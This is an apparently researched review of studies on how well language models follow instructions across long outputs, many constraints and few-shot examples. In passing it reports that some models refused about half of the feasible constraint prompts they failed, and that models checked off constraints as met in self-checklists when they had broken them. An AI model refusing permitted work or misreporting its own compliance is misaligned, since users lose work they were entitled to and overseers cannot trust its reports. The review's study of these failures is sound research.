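In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past errors lead to new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added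 the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that earlier mistakes did not automatically count again.

The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at that turn, so the length of the conversation was not their main problem. Larger models were more accurate in long conversations, but their size did not stop earlier mistakes from reducing their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the decline is in-context learning from bad examples, since a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a likely continuation.

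Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their working notes did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing earlier text has a serious drawback for a long report, because later sections need to stay consistent with what came before.

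Adding numbers is very different from keeping to a style, and some tasks are less prone to failure. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter stayed accurate where the running total of Sinha and colleagues had failed, because the model only had to add one each time. Numbered headings are also a written counter, so a model may keep track of them more reliably than of a position in the text that it never writes down.

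Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to ordinary writing in *Pigeonholing*. For each open-ended question, they collected 50 answers from a model. They then chose one at random, made it look as if the model had already given it two or five times, and collected 50 more. The table shows the average number of different answers in each set of 50, for 95 questions from real users.

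| Model | No earlier answer | Same answer twice before | Same answer five times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 33.8 | 7.9 |

Claude and Gemini often settled on a single wording after five repetitions, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. In another test, Nam and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with controversial claims. The models abandoned their usual position in 28% of answers when the conversation showed them taking the opposite position earlier, but in only 18% when the user took that opposite position. A model's apparent past statements can therefore influence it more than the user's opinion.

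Asking the same question repeatedly may itself encourage a model to repeat its answer, whereas the sections of a report are all different. None of these experiments includes a more direct test, which would be to insert a passage of long sentences into a report that had so far used short ones, then count the long sentences that follow.

Such a test could also help distinguish self-conditioning from simple fading. All runs of the same prompt should drift at a similar rate if the instruction only fades, but should diverge if lapses lead to more lapses. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of lapsing into long sentences in each section, rising to 20% after the first lapse. About two thirds of 20-section reports would have no lapse, while a report that first lapsed in section 5 would lapse in three more sections on average. If runs diverged like this, correcting the first lapse might help more than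 repeating the instruction later.

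## The view that many small failures compound

A model could follow an instruction equally well from the first section to the last and still rarely write a long text without a lapse, because even at a low, steady error rate, each section is another chance to make a mistake. This explanation doesn't assume that the instruction's influence fades or that the model miscounts.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each section of a model's output has probability p of keeping to short sentences, independently of the other sections. The probability that all n sections do so is then pⁿ.

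| Adherence per section | 20 sections clean | 100 sections clean | 500 sections clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Most users would call a model reliable if it followed a constraint in 99% of sections, but if failures are independent, only 37% of 100-section reports would follow it throughout. Raising that to 50% would require 99.3% adherence per section. If each section has three such constraints, a 100-section report has 300 chances to fail, and at 99% adherence to each constraint, just 5% of reports would have no failures.

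The strict standard accounts for much of this. At 99% adherence, a 100-section report contains one lapse on average, and 74% of reports contain no more than one, which a reader might not notice.

The calculation also holds only if failures are independent. If one report in a hundred ignored the instruction throughout and the other 99 followed it perfectly, adherence would still average 99%, but 99% of reports would be clean instead of 37%.

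### One to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva's August 2026 study of 15 models tests this arithmetic in detail, although it adds constraints to a short text instead of adding sections. One prompt might ask for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs made all 369,753 checks.

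The average pass rate per constraint fell gradually as the number of constraints, k, rose:

pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added constraint lowered the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve constraints were off by 0.2 percentage points on average.

The chance of meeting every constraint in a prompt fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. GPT-5.5 did best, with its success rate dropping below 50% at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus dropped below 50% at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

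Some of these thresholds are partly due to the output limit, which was 4,096 tokens for most models. Reasoning could use up those tokens before the model finished its answer. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five.

Structural constraints lost 7.3% of their starting pass rate with each added constraint, about twice the 3.6% that vocabulary constraints lost. A ban on a particular word kept 89% of its starting pass rate even when the prompt contained eight or more constraints.

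In these results, then, adding constraints creates more chances to fail and also makes each constraint less likely to be met. The second effect is not compounding, and it may partly come from the task itself. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, points out that constraints on the same text restrict one another, so each new one leaves fewer acceptable answers. In one set of programming tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% when there were five others.

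### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all the constraints together is roughly the product of the individual pass rates. The averages don't fit that conclusion. With eight constraints, the average individual pass rate was 41%, which would give a joint success rate of about 0.08% (0.41⁸). The observed joint rate was 5.7%, around 70 times higher.

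Averaging over unequal models explains part of the gap. At eight constraints, pass rates ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%. GPT-5.5 contributes three quarters of that, because 0.80⁸ is about 17%.

Differences in difficulty between constraints don't change the average joint success rate if the constraints are combined at random. Suppose half of the constraints have a 90% pass rate and half have 10%. A random pair is both easy a quarter of the time, both hard a quarter of the time, and mixed otherwise. The average joint success rate is 25%, the same as for two constraints at 50%. Easy constraints raise the average only if they tend to appear in the same prompts. That could have happened here, because Vasileva discarded about 82% of the eight-constraint combinations as contradictory. But her prediction,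 which accounts for such clustering by multiplying the pass rates of the constraints in each prompt, is still about four percentage points below the observed rate.

Failures that occur together probably account for most of the rest. A refusal breaks many constraints at once, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags in only 47% of its responses. When it didn't, the program checked the whole response, including any reasoning, and many constraints failed together. When Gemini produced a clean answer, it tended to meet every constraint. Its pass rate at eight constraints was 30%, so if nearly all of those passes came from perfect answers, Gemini alone would add two points to the 15-model average.

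Vasileva bases the claim that constraints fail independently on correlations within each model. She measured how strongly failures were correlated for each pair of constraints, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always fail together, and took the median across models. The average over all pairs was 0.067. The strongest correlations, about 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences also fails a constraint that its sentences' first letters spell a given word.

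The median gives little weight to the few models with many refusals or missing tags. Also, even weak correlations between pairs of failures can make the product of the pass rates much too low an estimate of how often a model meets all eight constraints. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, a model with a 41% pass rate on each constraint would meet all eight about 0.5% of the time under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated outcomes. That is six times the rate under independence.

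Multiplying the success rates for individual instructions gives a better prediction for GPT-4o in tests by Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*. They combined up to ten instructions in one prompt and left out combinations that conflict. Kutomanov reports that with ten instructions, GPT-4o followed individual instructions 85% of the time and all ten 21% of the time. If failures were independent, it would follow all ten 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, of the time. The instructions varied widely in difficulty. Harada and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was given only one instruction, it produced an exact number of characters 62% of the time but always obeyed a ban on commas.

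### Planning, correction and retries

If failures were largely due to chance, retrying should help a great deal. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁵).

Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. This raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, when independent attempts should have raised it by 51 to 54. The five texts were nearly always different, but the attempts tended to fail on the same prompts. With five attempts instead of one, Claude 4.6 Opus's success rate fell below 50% at five constraints rather than three.

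She also asked models to check and revise their own answers. This raised GPT-5.5's threshold from seven constraints to eight and its overall success rate by 3.7 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had more errors to correct, gained 11.5 points, and Claude 4.7 Opus gained nothing. Overall, retries and self-correction each let models handle only one or two more constraints.

Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same token allowance. The fitted curves for both conditions give a pass rate of 64% per constraint at eight constraints. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus wrote a plan every time they were asked, so missing plans do not explain the result for those two models.

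The planning result may not apply to long reports, because the texts tested were short and had little to organise. An outline could be more useful for 20 sections. The retry result is harder to reconcile with the compounding view. Models largely fail the same prompts from one attempt to the next, which shows that many failures aren't random slips.

### Hundreds of instructions

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger numbers of instructions. Its benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes every word on a list of up to 500. With 500 words on the list, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them. A model would need to include each word about 99.86% of the time to have an even chance of including all 500.

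The share of words included fell as the list grew, whereas it would have stayed level if each word's chance of inclusion did not depend on the length of the list. Kutomanov summarises three patterns of decline. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then dropped quickly. It declined steadily for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and exponentially for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Most errors on long lists were omissions. With 150 to 200 words, models were noticeably more likely to miss words near the end of the list, but with the longest lists the errors were spread evenly.

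This decline could come partly from the task itself, because fitting 500 unrelated terms into one coherent report is difficult. IFScale records only whether a word appears somewhere in the report, so it can't be used to measure whether adherence falls as the report gets longer.

The 2025 scores are out of date. Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, describes a new run of the benchmark in its 2026 blog post *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* and reports roughly a tenfold improvement in a year. But an all-or-nothing standard is still hard to meet in other tests with many rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) used 10 to 160 rules and varied their format and their place in the prompt. Kutomanov reports that once there were 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one, regardless of format or placement.

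### A steady error rate or a rising one

We can't tell from the share of clean reports whether a model drifts. Suppose one model has a constant 1% chance of a lapse in each of 100 sections. A second model drifts, and its chance of a lapse rises steadily from zero in the first section to 2% in the last. Both produce clean reports about 37% of the time and average one lapse per report. But three quarters of the second model's lapses fall in the second half of the report, compared with half of the first model's.

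Earlier results are mixed. Contradictions grew roughly linearly in *Lost in Stories*, which fits a steady error rate, but Wu and colleagues found a decline after about 4,000 tokens, which suggests drift.

Compounding at a steady rate also can't explain why two models in VOLTBench got fewer sections right when asked for 500 sections than when asked for 200. Apparently 40 sections had special requirements in the shorter task and 100 did in the longer one, so at a steady rate the models should have got 2.5 times as many right. Because the number fell instead, their success rate on these sections must have dropped by more than 60%.

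A constant risk of stopping early can explain part of the pattern. If a model has a 1% chance of stopping after each section, it will write about 63 sections on average when asked for 100, 87 when asked for 200 and 99 when asked for 500. This resembles the levelling off that He and colleagues saw beyond 100 sections, but a constant risk can't make the number of sections fall as the request grows. If the number does fall, the longer request must have made the models more likely to stop, skip sections or get them wrong.

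In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to process many items from one prompt, such as a batch of film reviews. Performance declined slightly with 20 to 100 items and collapsed with more. With a steady error rate, the share of correct items would stay level and the chance of getting every item right would fall fastest at the beginning, so neither measure would show this pattern.

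Kutomanov measured the effect of position directly by having GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, copy lists of random nouns while applying rules such as replacing "lake" with "stone" wherever it appeared. The text has no meaning and the rules don't conflict, so the model never runs out of material, and one correct replacement doesn't make another harder. The model made 642,430 replacements in texts of 20 to 10,240 words, with up to 256 rules at once.

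Accuracy was roughly constant at the start of an answer. Beyond a certain point, each doubling of the position in the answer divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 14. At that rate, accuracy of 99% would fall to 87% after one doubling and to 32% after two. This is drift within a single answer, but some of the decline may have another cause. The model sometimes dropped words or lost the line structure, and Kutomanov counted replacements as errors when this made them impossible to match to the source text.

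Longer texts also had lower accuracy from the beginning. Each doubling of total length reduced the odds of a correct replacement near the start by a factor of four to six. A study comparing short and long outputs could therefore find lower adherence in the long ones even if adherence never fell within a text.

Copying nouns is very different from writing a report, and newer models may not behave the same way. But the distinction affects whether a user should divide a report into separately written parts. Doing so should reduce the total number of lapses if the error rate rises with position or total length, but it won't if lapses only accumulate at a steady rate.

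## Why examples in the prompt do not fix length, format or style

When written instructions keep failing, a user can paste in a finished report and ask for another one like it. An example can show properties that the user can't put into words. Most people could supply five of their own emails, for instance, even though few could list the habits that make those emails recognisable.

### The case for examples

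Theories of in-context learning give this idea a more formal basis. Roughly, a model learns many tasks in pre-training, and the examples in a prompt show it which one to perform. Do, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Context Learning*, point out that several of these theories depend on a strong assumption. If P_M is the probability that the model gives to a text X, and P_T is the probability of that text in the task's real data, the theories assume that:

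P_M(X) = P_T(X)

According to these theories, the model already knows what texts of this kind look like, and good examples only have to show it that this kind is wanted. The theories don't guarantee that a few examples will be enough if the model has never learned how a particular company writes its incident reports.

Examples can still achieve a lot. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used them to make base models answer like chatbots without fine-tuning, the second with only three examples. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested that three-example prompt on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. On opening questions, the base version of Llama-2-70B scored 7.61 with the prompt, slightly above the official chat version's 7.37. Most base models scored below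 their chat versions, as Llama-3-8B did (6.84 against 8.29).

Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the examples mattered. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 with no examples, 6.99 with the three question-and-answer pairs, and 6.94 with the answers alone. When they paired the questions with answers to quite different kinds of question, so that even the style was wrong, the score fell to 4.13. The model was evidently picking up the style of the answers. Removing the prompt's list of written rules made little difference, so examples seem to work better than written instructions for a base model.

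### Five examples of the same length

MT-Bench measures general quality, so a model can do well on it without matching the length or format of its examples. Do and colleagues tested length directly. They asked five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to summarise 100 chat conversations, and gave them five example summaries of exactly 17 tokens each, counting every word or punctuation mark as a token. Fewer than 5% of the answers had 17 tokens.

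| Model | Mean tokens | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 35 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2, chat version | 50 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, base | 88 | 145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 272 | 379 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 281 | 265 |

Matching the exact length is a strict standard, since a person who read five short summaries would probably write another short one without counting its words. The averages are stronger evidence, because even the best model wrote twice as much as the examples. For four of the five models, the standard deviation exceeds the mean, so some answers must have been very long. The base models may have finished the summary and kept writing, perhaps by inventing another conversation, since their prompt was a series of conversations and summaries.

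Using three or ten examples instead of five gave similar results. The researchers also tried using only examples with the top score for a quality such as informativeness. Only 4% to 40% of the models' own summaries got the top score for informativeness. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest share, but it often copied the conversation instead of summarising it.

### A proof that examples are not enough

Do and colleagues also offer a proof that examples cannot make a model match a task if the two differ to begin with. It has two assumptions. The first is that the model and the task give different probabilities to at least one text. The second is that they agree on what is impossible, so that any event with zero probability for one also has zero probability for the other. The proof then works by contradiction:

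1. Suppose that some set of examples D makes the model match the task exactly, so that P_M(X | D) = P_T(X) for every event X.
2. Once the model has seen D, any event that contradicts D has zero probability. By step 1, it has zero probability in the task too.
3. By the second assumption, the model must have given such events zero probability even before it saw D.
4. So D was certain from the start. Learning something certain changes nothing, which means that P_M(X | D) = P_M(X).
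5. It follows that P_M(X) = P_T(X) for every X, which contradicts the first assumption.

Step 2 is the weak point because it requires the match to cover events that involve the examples, while a user only needs the answers to match. Suppose a model writes a short summary 30% of the time without examples, and the task calls for one 90% of the time. Both assumptions hold, but five short examples could still raise the model's rate to exactly 90%, so the conclusion doesn't follow for answers alone.

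The proof also gives no estimate of how large the remaining mismatch would be. Its steps would work equally well if D were a written guideline, so it can't explain why stating a property should work better than showing it. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover the answers a model would actually choose, and that experiments can't confirm the result. Their case therefore depends on the measurements.

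### What an example leaves open

A simpler explanation for those measurements is that an example doesn't show which of its properties the user requires. Five 17-token summaries fit the rule "exactly 17 tokens", but they also fit "under 20 tokens", "keep it brief" and "as long as the conversation deserves".

But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because five examples of identical length would be very unlikely under a looser rule. Suppose the only possible rules are "exactly 17 tokens" and "anything from 10 to 30 tokens", with all 21 lengths equally likely under the second. The chance of five 17-token examples under the looser rule is (1/21)⁵, or about 1 in 4 million. A reader who counted the tokens would therefore have strong evidence for the exact rule, whereas a single example would favour it by only 21 to 1. Either the models had no precise count of each example, or their training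 data contained so few texts with such a rule that they gave it a very low probability.

Stating the number tells the model which rule applies, although the model still has to count. Do and colleagues added a sentence telling Mistral's chat version to maintain a given property, and for most properties, more answers then maintained it. The improvement was largest for the number of tokens and sentences.

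### Stating the property

A method called LongGuide converts up to 50 examples into written guidelines. One guideline gives the range and average of the examples' lengths. For the conversation summaries, the range was 1 to 4 sentences and 5 to 51 words, with an average of 22 words. A second guideline describes qualities such as clarity and brevity, based on the model's own grades for the examples. LongGuide then tries each guideline alone, both together, and neither, and keeps whichever option works best on the examples.

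The table shows how the length guideline affected ROUGE-L scores on four of the seven tasks. ROUGE-L measures how much of a human-written answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. ChatGPT here is a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The prompts with examples contained three to five of them.

| Task | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, with examples | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, with examples |
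|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 22.2 → 27.6 | 27.1 → 27.8 | 23.8 → 29.2 | 22.2 → 30.0 |
| Summarising CNN and Daily Mail news | 19.2 → 22.5 | 17.6 → 15.2 | 20.1 → 22.4 | 14.5 → 18.2 |
| Writing text from given words | 10.1 → 24.2 | 4.0 → 25.1 | 24.2 → 34.4 | 22.1 → 38.1 |
| Simplifying Wikipedia pages (SWiPE) | 36.6 → 32.5 | 39.5 → 29.5 | 45.1 → 37.8 | 33.7 → 16.7 |

Across all seven tasks, the length guideline raised the score in 23 of 28 comparisons, with the largest gains where the models had been writing far too much. Adding examples alone lowered the score in 10 of 14 comparisons with a prompt that had none. Do and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of these tasks in training, and that the examples made the prompts less familiar and led to refusals.

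The length guideline lowered scores in the other five comparisons. Four were on SWiPE, where the human-written simplifications vary so much in length that an average is a poor guide to any particular page. The fifth was Mistral's news summaries with examples, where the margin of error was so wide that the drop may be due to chance. LongGuide's last step avoided these losses by dropping the length guideline or, in one case, combining it with the quality guideline.

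Stating the wrong property can also do more damage than giving an example. In a test on general chat requests, five examples from a different data set lowered ChatGPT's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model from 11.1% to 8.1%. A length guideline drawn from those examples, used without them, lowered it to 4.7%. The model seems to have followed the stated range more closely than the examples, which helps only if the range is right.

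Most of the texts in these tests are a few sentences long, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The tests compare ways of conveying a short length, so they don't show whether a model could maintain a stated property across 20 sections.

### One example alongside a stated length

Xiao and colleagues added one example to prompts that already stated the target. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average error without and with the example. The third row comes from ELI5, a collection of general questions that call for long answers.

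| Type of text | Error in words | Error in tokens | Error in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of government reports | 60.6 → 141.2 | 52.0 → 59.5 | 3.83 → 4.09 |
| Biographies | 55.1 → 38.9 | 78.9 → 27.7 | 2.67 → 1.25 |
| Answers to general questions | 46.1 → 33.3 | 59.8 → 30.6 | 1.82 → 2.74 |

On government reports, the example more than doubled the error in words, to over half the average target of 250 words. The share of summaries within ten words of the target fell from 6% to 0.2%. Two other models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, also did worse on word targets for these reports when given the example. Across the three models and three units of length, the example increased the error in eight of nine cases on government reports but reduced it in seven of nine on biographies.

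Xiao and colleagues call the effect unstable and don't explain why the reports were different. The length of the prompt may be the reason. An example of summarising a government report has to include another long report, while an example biography needs only a name and a short text. In LIFEBENCH, Zhang and colleagues found that most models controlled length less well when the input was longer.

An example helped more reliably when it showed the model a procedure. Adding one to a prompt that used the researchers' running counter reduced the error in 15 of 18 cases on reports and biographies, though Qwen3-8B again did worse on word targets.

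### Imitating a person's style

Examples should help most with style, because instructions can't describe a voice as completely as a number specifies a length. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, could imitate the writing of 400 ordinary people. Each prompt contained five random samples of one person's writing and a neutral summary of another text by the same person. The model had to write that text in the person's style, at an average length of about 300 to 600 words, depending on the genre. Each model wrote more than 40,000 texts.

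The researchers trained two kinds of classifier on the authors' real writing. An attribution classifier lists the five people most likely to have written a text. A verification classifier predicts whether the same person wrote the model's text and the original. The table gives results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators, without and with the five samples. The last column shows how often the attribution classifier's list included the right author for genuine texts.

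| Genre | Authors | Verification accepts the text | Attribution includes the author | Same, for genuine texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 93.9% → 97.4% | 87.7% → 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 150 | 86.0% → 96.4% | 28.9% → 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 53.3% → 65.9% | 19.1% → 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 100 | 10.4% → 21.3% | 19.6% → 44.3% | 95.5% |

The news scores are high, but the verification classifier also accepted 94% of articles from a model given no samples of the journalist's writing. These classifiers respond to subject matter as well as style, and journalists tend to cover particular subjects. The gain from adding samples is therefore a better measure of imitation than the final score. By that measure the samples helped, roughly doubling the attribution rate for emails, forum posts and blogs. But the model's forum posts and blogs were still attributed to the author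 less than half as often as genuine ones.

Choosing the samples more carefully didn't reliably help either. When Wang and colleagues picked samples on the same topic as the new text, the share of emails attributed to the intended author fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. They suggest that similar samples show less of an author's range. Using samples of similar length to the new text raised the share of forum posts that passed an AI-text detector as human from 10.9% to 51.5%, but lowered the share that matched the author on measured features of style from 71.8% to 56.6%.

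*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) helps explain how samples can change a model's style without producing a good imitation. Qwen3-32B wrote posts in the style of 50 bloggers, and a neural network trained to recognise authors compared the results with real posts. The network gave an average similarity of 0.756 to groups of posts by the same blogger and 0.626 to groups by different bloggers. The model's posts scored 0.484 against the target blogger without samples and 0.508 with five. Yet when Sawant compared the model's posts only with one another, the network could identify quite accurately which blogger each was meant to imitate. The samples changed the model's style, but only within a range that remained different from the bloggers' styles.

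The bloggers all wrote between 1999 and 2004, so their writing shares a period and a medium that the model's does not. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much the model differs from people in general. Samples may also have more effect on other models. In a smaller test with GLM-4, scores varied much more between prompting methods, from 0.417 to 0.576, though all stayed below the similarity between different bloggers.

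Results for newer models are no better. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by one person, each about 700 words long, and asked for a fourth on a different kind of product. They chose the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144, which should have made the task easier. They counted an imitation as successful if a version of the network that Sawant used placed it close enough to the person's real reviews.

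| Model | Success, simple prompt | Success, with style guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% |

Gemini did best partly by copying sentences from the samples. Its reviews contained 743 exact matches under the simple prompt and 690 under the prompt that explicitly forbade copying. Two sets of real reviews by the same people had only 58 such matches between them. Gemini resembled its examples in a way the user did not want, as Qwen2.5-7B did when it repeated a conversation instead of summarising it.

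Written guidance helped much less with style than with length. In Gupta and Ishihara's test, it made little difference to style for most models. Sawant had Qwen3-32B read up to ten posts, describe the blogger's style, and then write from the description alone. The model followed the description but did not reproduce the style. Its similarity score was 0.502, almost the same as with five samples. A second model, acting as judge, made its own list of each blogger's traits and found 54% of them in the generated posts, but only 43% in the blogger's real posts.

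All three studies rely mainly on software to judge style, and human readers might be easier to satisfy. The texts are also short, so the results provide little evidence about drift over a long report.

### Adding more examples

Adding more examples seems to do little to improve style. Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten and saw hardly any change in their four measures. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with up to 20 excerpts per author, in which imitation was best with five.

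More examples can improve general quality. When Do and colleagues gave ChatGPT 10 to 50 examples instead of three to five, its score rose on all three tasks tested, including from 33.7 to 44.0 on SWiPE. But it had scored 45.1 on SWiPE with no examples, so the extra examples only reversed most of the drop caused by the first few. Adding LongGuide's guidelines raised the score further on all three tasks.

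Zhao and colleagues found that base models' scores on opening questions rose with up to about 20 or 30 examples and then levelled off. They contrast this with earlier work in which many examples helped with summarisation, translation and classification. But gains can level off in such tasks too. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), where the task was to sort banking questions into 77 categories, extra examples brought diminishing returns, and changing their order shifted accuracy by 2 to 3%. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports small gains that soon levelled off and then reversed near the limit of the context window. Both papers suggest that examples compete for the model's attention as their number grows.

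The strongest evidence that examples help comes from a comparison with fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did better on opening questions with 3 to 30 high-quality examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning on the same examples. Fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to catch up. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods were about equal up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning did better. A user with only a few good examples may therefore lose little by not fine-tuning, at least in general answer quality.

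The models did worse on follow-up questions as the number of examples in the prompt increased, eventually scoring below a base model with no examples. Fine-tuning on the same data improved these scores. Every example showed a single question and answer, and the researchers suspect that the models stuck to this pattern when the conversation continued. Extending the original three examples to two exchanges each raised Llama's score on follow-up questions from 5.31 to 6.44, so the models had apparently treated an accidental feature of the examples as part of the task.

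Using thirty 5,000-word reports as examples would add about 195,000 tokens to the prompt. None of these studies asked a model to imitate texts close to 5,000 words long. The reviews in Gupta and Ishihara's test were among the longest, at about 700 words each.

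## Is the instruction forgotten, or remembered and not obeyed?

Models often break an explicit rule partway through a long output. If the rule has lost its influence by section 12 of a report, repeating it there should get the model to follow it again. If the model can still draw on the rule but something else outweighs it, such as a habit from training or a newer request, repeating it should help less. If the model can't count its words, repeating a length limit should hardly help.

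One way to investigate this is to ask the model to state the rule just as it breaks it. Several researchers did this in 2026, almost always in conversations rather than in one long answer.

### Models that recite the rules they break

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. In this benchmark, DriftBench, a model writes a research proposal under one of four conditions:

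- **Single turn:** the model writes one proposal.
- **Neutral:** over six turns, the user only says "Continue."
- **Pressure:** over six turns, the user asks for changes such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component."
- **Checkpoints:** the user applies the same pressure, but the model also has to go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the brief, so that the question could not affect the original. A run counts as "knows but violates" if the last restatement is at least 80% accurate but the final proposal breaks or stretches a hard constraint. Every restatement that the output limit did not cut short was at least 80% accurate.

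The table gives the "knows but violates" rate under pressure, according to two different judge models.

| Model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

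The measured rate depends heavily on the judge, and in 91% of the cases Opus counted, the proposal had only stretched a constraint. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. Pressure therefore does increase violations, but the highest rates in the table overstate how often a proposal plainly breaks the brief.

The timing doesn't look like gradual fading. Under pressure, Flash-Lite's rate was already 42% after the first turn, before the user had asked for any changes. It jumped to 79% at turn 2 and reached 87% at turn 5. Average adherence, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 3.77 in a single turn, 3.66 after six neutral turns and 3.45 after six turns of pressure. The user's requests seem to have mattered more than the number of turns. The conversations also filled at most 6.3% of the context window, so the brief was always available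 to the model.

Checkpoints helped only some models. The rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judged by GPT-5.4. It barely changed for Llama-3.3-70B and Flash-Lite, and did not change for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If forgetting the brief were the only problem, going back over it twice should have lowered the rate more.

"Knows but violates" may overstate the models' awareness. Kruthof's prompts asked for a checklist of constraints with the final proposal. Across five commercial models, the checklist covered the broken constraint in up to 229 of 282 cases. It marked the constraint as met in 223 of those and never flagged a violation. The models could repeat the rule, but they either failed to detect that they had broken it or read it more loosely than the judge did.

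Failure rates also varied by type of constraint. Models failed to satisfy 2.5% of prohibitions but 19.8% of resource limits. A model has to track a resource limit across the whole plan, because each added component uses up more of it.

### Obedience without recall, and recall without obedience

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether models keep following a rule when nobody presses them to abandon it. The user stated one lasting rule, such as "all responses in exactly three bullet points", then asked ordinary questions on related subjects without repeating it. The researchers scored seven models after 3 to 12 turns and, in a copy of the conversation, asked them to state the rule.

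The models failed 79 of 875 tests, and in 70 of those failures they could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures. The other models could still state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures.

These figures may overcount violations because an answer also failed if it obeyed the rule but handled the user's latest question badly. In a follow-up with 70 answers, Zhu and Yuan scored rule-following and question-handling separately. Thirty answers failed the combined test, but only 13 broke the rule. Some of the 70 "recalled but violated" cases may therefore not be violations.

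A separate check tested six models on the rule alone, in conversations of up to 50 turns. At turn 50, the models broke the rule in 7 of 72 tests but could state it every time. Five of the seven failures required the model to count something in its own answer. These five support the counting view, because the model remembered the rule and apparently tried to follow it, but got the number wrong.

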